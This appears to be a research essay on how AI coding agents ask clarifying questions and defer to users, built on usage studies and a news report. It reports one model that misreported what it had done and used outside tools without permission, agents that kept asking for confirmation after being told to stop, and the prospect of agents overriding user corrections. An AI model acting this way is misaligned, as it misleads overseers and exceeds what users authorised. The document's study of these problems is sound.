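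Agents may ask some questions for reasons other than uncertainty about what a person wants. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a project in which a person directed coding agents as they sped up programs for graphics chips. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked the person 35 multiple-choice questions, and 24 of them included an option to stop or accept the work as it was. An agent might ask such a question because it was unsure how much speed the person wanted, or because it had learned to bring tasks to an end.

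### Independent records

Outside researchers found a much lower rate of asking. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who chose to publish their records, about 69% of them with Claude Code. Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and objected to its work after about 46% of prompts, about 15 times as often as it asked.

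Baumann and colleagues call the difference from Anthropic's figures surprising. One possible reason is that they counted fewer things as questions. Their example of a clarifying stop is a call to a tool that shows the user a set of options. The data contain 3.8 such calls per 100 prompts, close to the reported rate, although some of those prompts went to agents other than Claude. A count based only on that tool would miss questions that Claude typed as ordinary text. The users also differ. Those in this dataset were early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the recording software.

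Interruptions are also hard to interpret. Presenting a finished plan makes up only 0.1% of the agents' tool calls, but 14.7% of their last actions before a user interrupted. In the off-switch game, proposing a plan and waiting for an answer is the cooperative move. Here, a user's rejection of the plan is recorded as an interruption, so a study that compares questions with interruptions may count some of an agent's most deferential actions against it.

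Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for visible breakdowns in 20,574 sessions with several coding agents. About a quarter of the sessions came from an earlier release of the SWE-chat data, so the two studies overlap. A language model found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent did. In 27% of them the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those the developer had left an important gap in the request. For example, one developer asked for pagination, wanting separate pages, and the agent built a single page that scrolls endlessly.

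In about 1,900 episodes, an agent filled a gap with a wrong guess. A transcript can't show whether the agent was unsure and guessed anyway or never considered the other reading. The study also leaves out gaps that agents filled correctly, so it doesn't show how often guessing was a mistake.

Some agents kept asking for confirmation after users had told them not to, even when the users repeated the instruction. This is the best evidence in these records that agents ask out of trained habit, because an agent that asks in order to learn what someone wants should treat that instruction as strong evidence that the person doesn't want to be asked. However, the agents may have lost track of the instruction, and Tang and colleagues don't report how common this behavior was.

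The analysis also excluded preferences and values, on the grounds that chat logs can't reliably reveal them. Larger samples of the same logs won't solve that problem, so researchers would need to ask users what they wanted.

### Trouble staying within authorised tasks

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even if that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026).

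The model was also better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. Models therefore don't automatically get better at seeking permission as they become more capable, and they can get worse at it from one version to the next.

The decision is weaker evidence about why AI systems defer. It isn't clear from the published accounts how sure GPT-6.1 Astra was of what its users wanted. It could have known that a user wanted a report finished and still had no permission to upload her data to an outside service. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra had erred towards asking when information was missing. That tendency may do little to stop an agent that has all the information it needs but lacks permission.

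### Following one user over time

The theory's most distinctive predictions are about how an agent changes as it gets to know someone, and the published usage studies haven't tested them. Testing them requires an agent that remembers its user between sessions, or at least reads a record of her preferences. If the agent starts each session knowing nothing about her, a decline in its questions must have another cause, such as the user learning to write clearer requests.

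The simplest measure is whether an agent asks a user about her preferences less often over time. The overall rate could mislead if her mix of tasks changes. Suppose an agent at first asks in 8% of turns on simple tasks and 16% on complex ones, and 80% of a new user's turns involve simple tasks. Its overall rate is 9.6%. Six months later, it has learned enough about her to ask in only 6% of turns on simple tasks and 12% on complex ones, but she now trusts it with harder work, and only 20% of her turns involve simple tasks. The overall rate has risen to 10.8%, even though the agent asks less often on both kinds of task.

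Changes in the model also make these records harder to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Some of that fall probably came from better models rather than from Claude knowing the staff better. Researchers could compare new and long-standing users in the same week, on the same model and the same kinds of task. But people who found the agent's questions annoying may have already stopped using the product, which would skew the comparison. A better test would turn the agent's memory on for a random half of users who agree to take part.

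If the questions decline, the next test is whether they return when the task changes. Suppose an agent has spent months tidying a user's internal drafts, and she then gives it a folder of client contracts. It should start asking again, because what she wants done with drafts is a poor guide to what she wants done with contracts. If she only switches file formats, it may need to check some facts but should have few new questions about her wishes. An agent that had merely learned to ask less in long relationships would ask few questions in both cases.

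Researchers should also check whether users' answers affect what the agent does. They could find users whom the agent had asked the same question, such as whether to delete or archive old drafts, and compare what it did the next time for those who gave different answers. If it archived drafts for 90% of the users who had said "archive" and 85% of those who had said "delete", the answers had little effect. Researchers who looked only at the first group could wrongly conclude that the agent was following users' answers.

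The hardest thing to measure is whether the agent still accepts corrections after working with the same person for a long time. An interruption halts Claude Code from outside, so the evidence of deference has to come from what the agent does when it resumes. In one session, a user asked for a change to a README file (a project's introductory document), but the agent began installing software. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. A researcher would record whether the agent then edited the file or tried to install the software again.

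In Milli and colleagues' simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it obeyed only about as often as the human's orders were right. A researcher with usage records could roughly estimate how often a user's corrections are right from how often she later reverses them. The theory predicts that an agent will become less willing to accept corrections from users who often reverse them, particularly on matters where it has seen many of their decisions. But agents also fail to follow corrections that they forget or can't carry out, so the researcher would have to separate those failures from cases where the agent understood the correction and overrode it.

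Anthropic could do much of this with data it already has, since it has charted interruptions and approvals by how long people have used Claude Code. Outside researchers have less access. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three research groups study conversations with Claude, including about 250,000 from Claude Code, but they received only aggregate results. According to Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), each study draws its own random sample from its own period, which protects privacy but prevents researchers from following one person over time.

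The public records are smaller, but they let researchers follow a project from one session to the next. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with a visible breakdown, the next session in the same project also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. The agents may have failed to learn from corrections, or some projects may be harder than others.

Many programmers keep a file of standing instructions that their AI agent reads at the start of each session. In a public project, the file's history shows when they added each instruction. Researchers could use these dates to check whether the agent stops asking about a preference once the user writes it down but keeps asking about others. This would not show whether the agent can learn preferences from experience.
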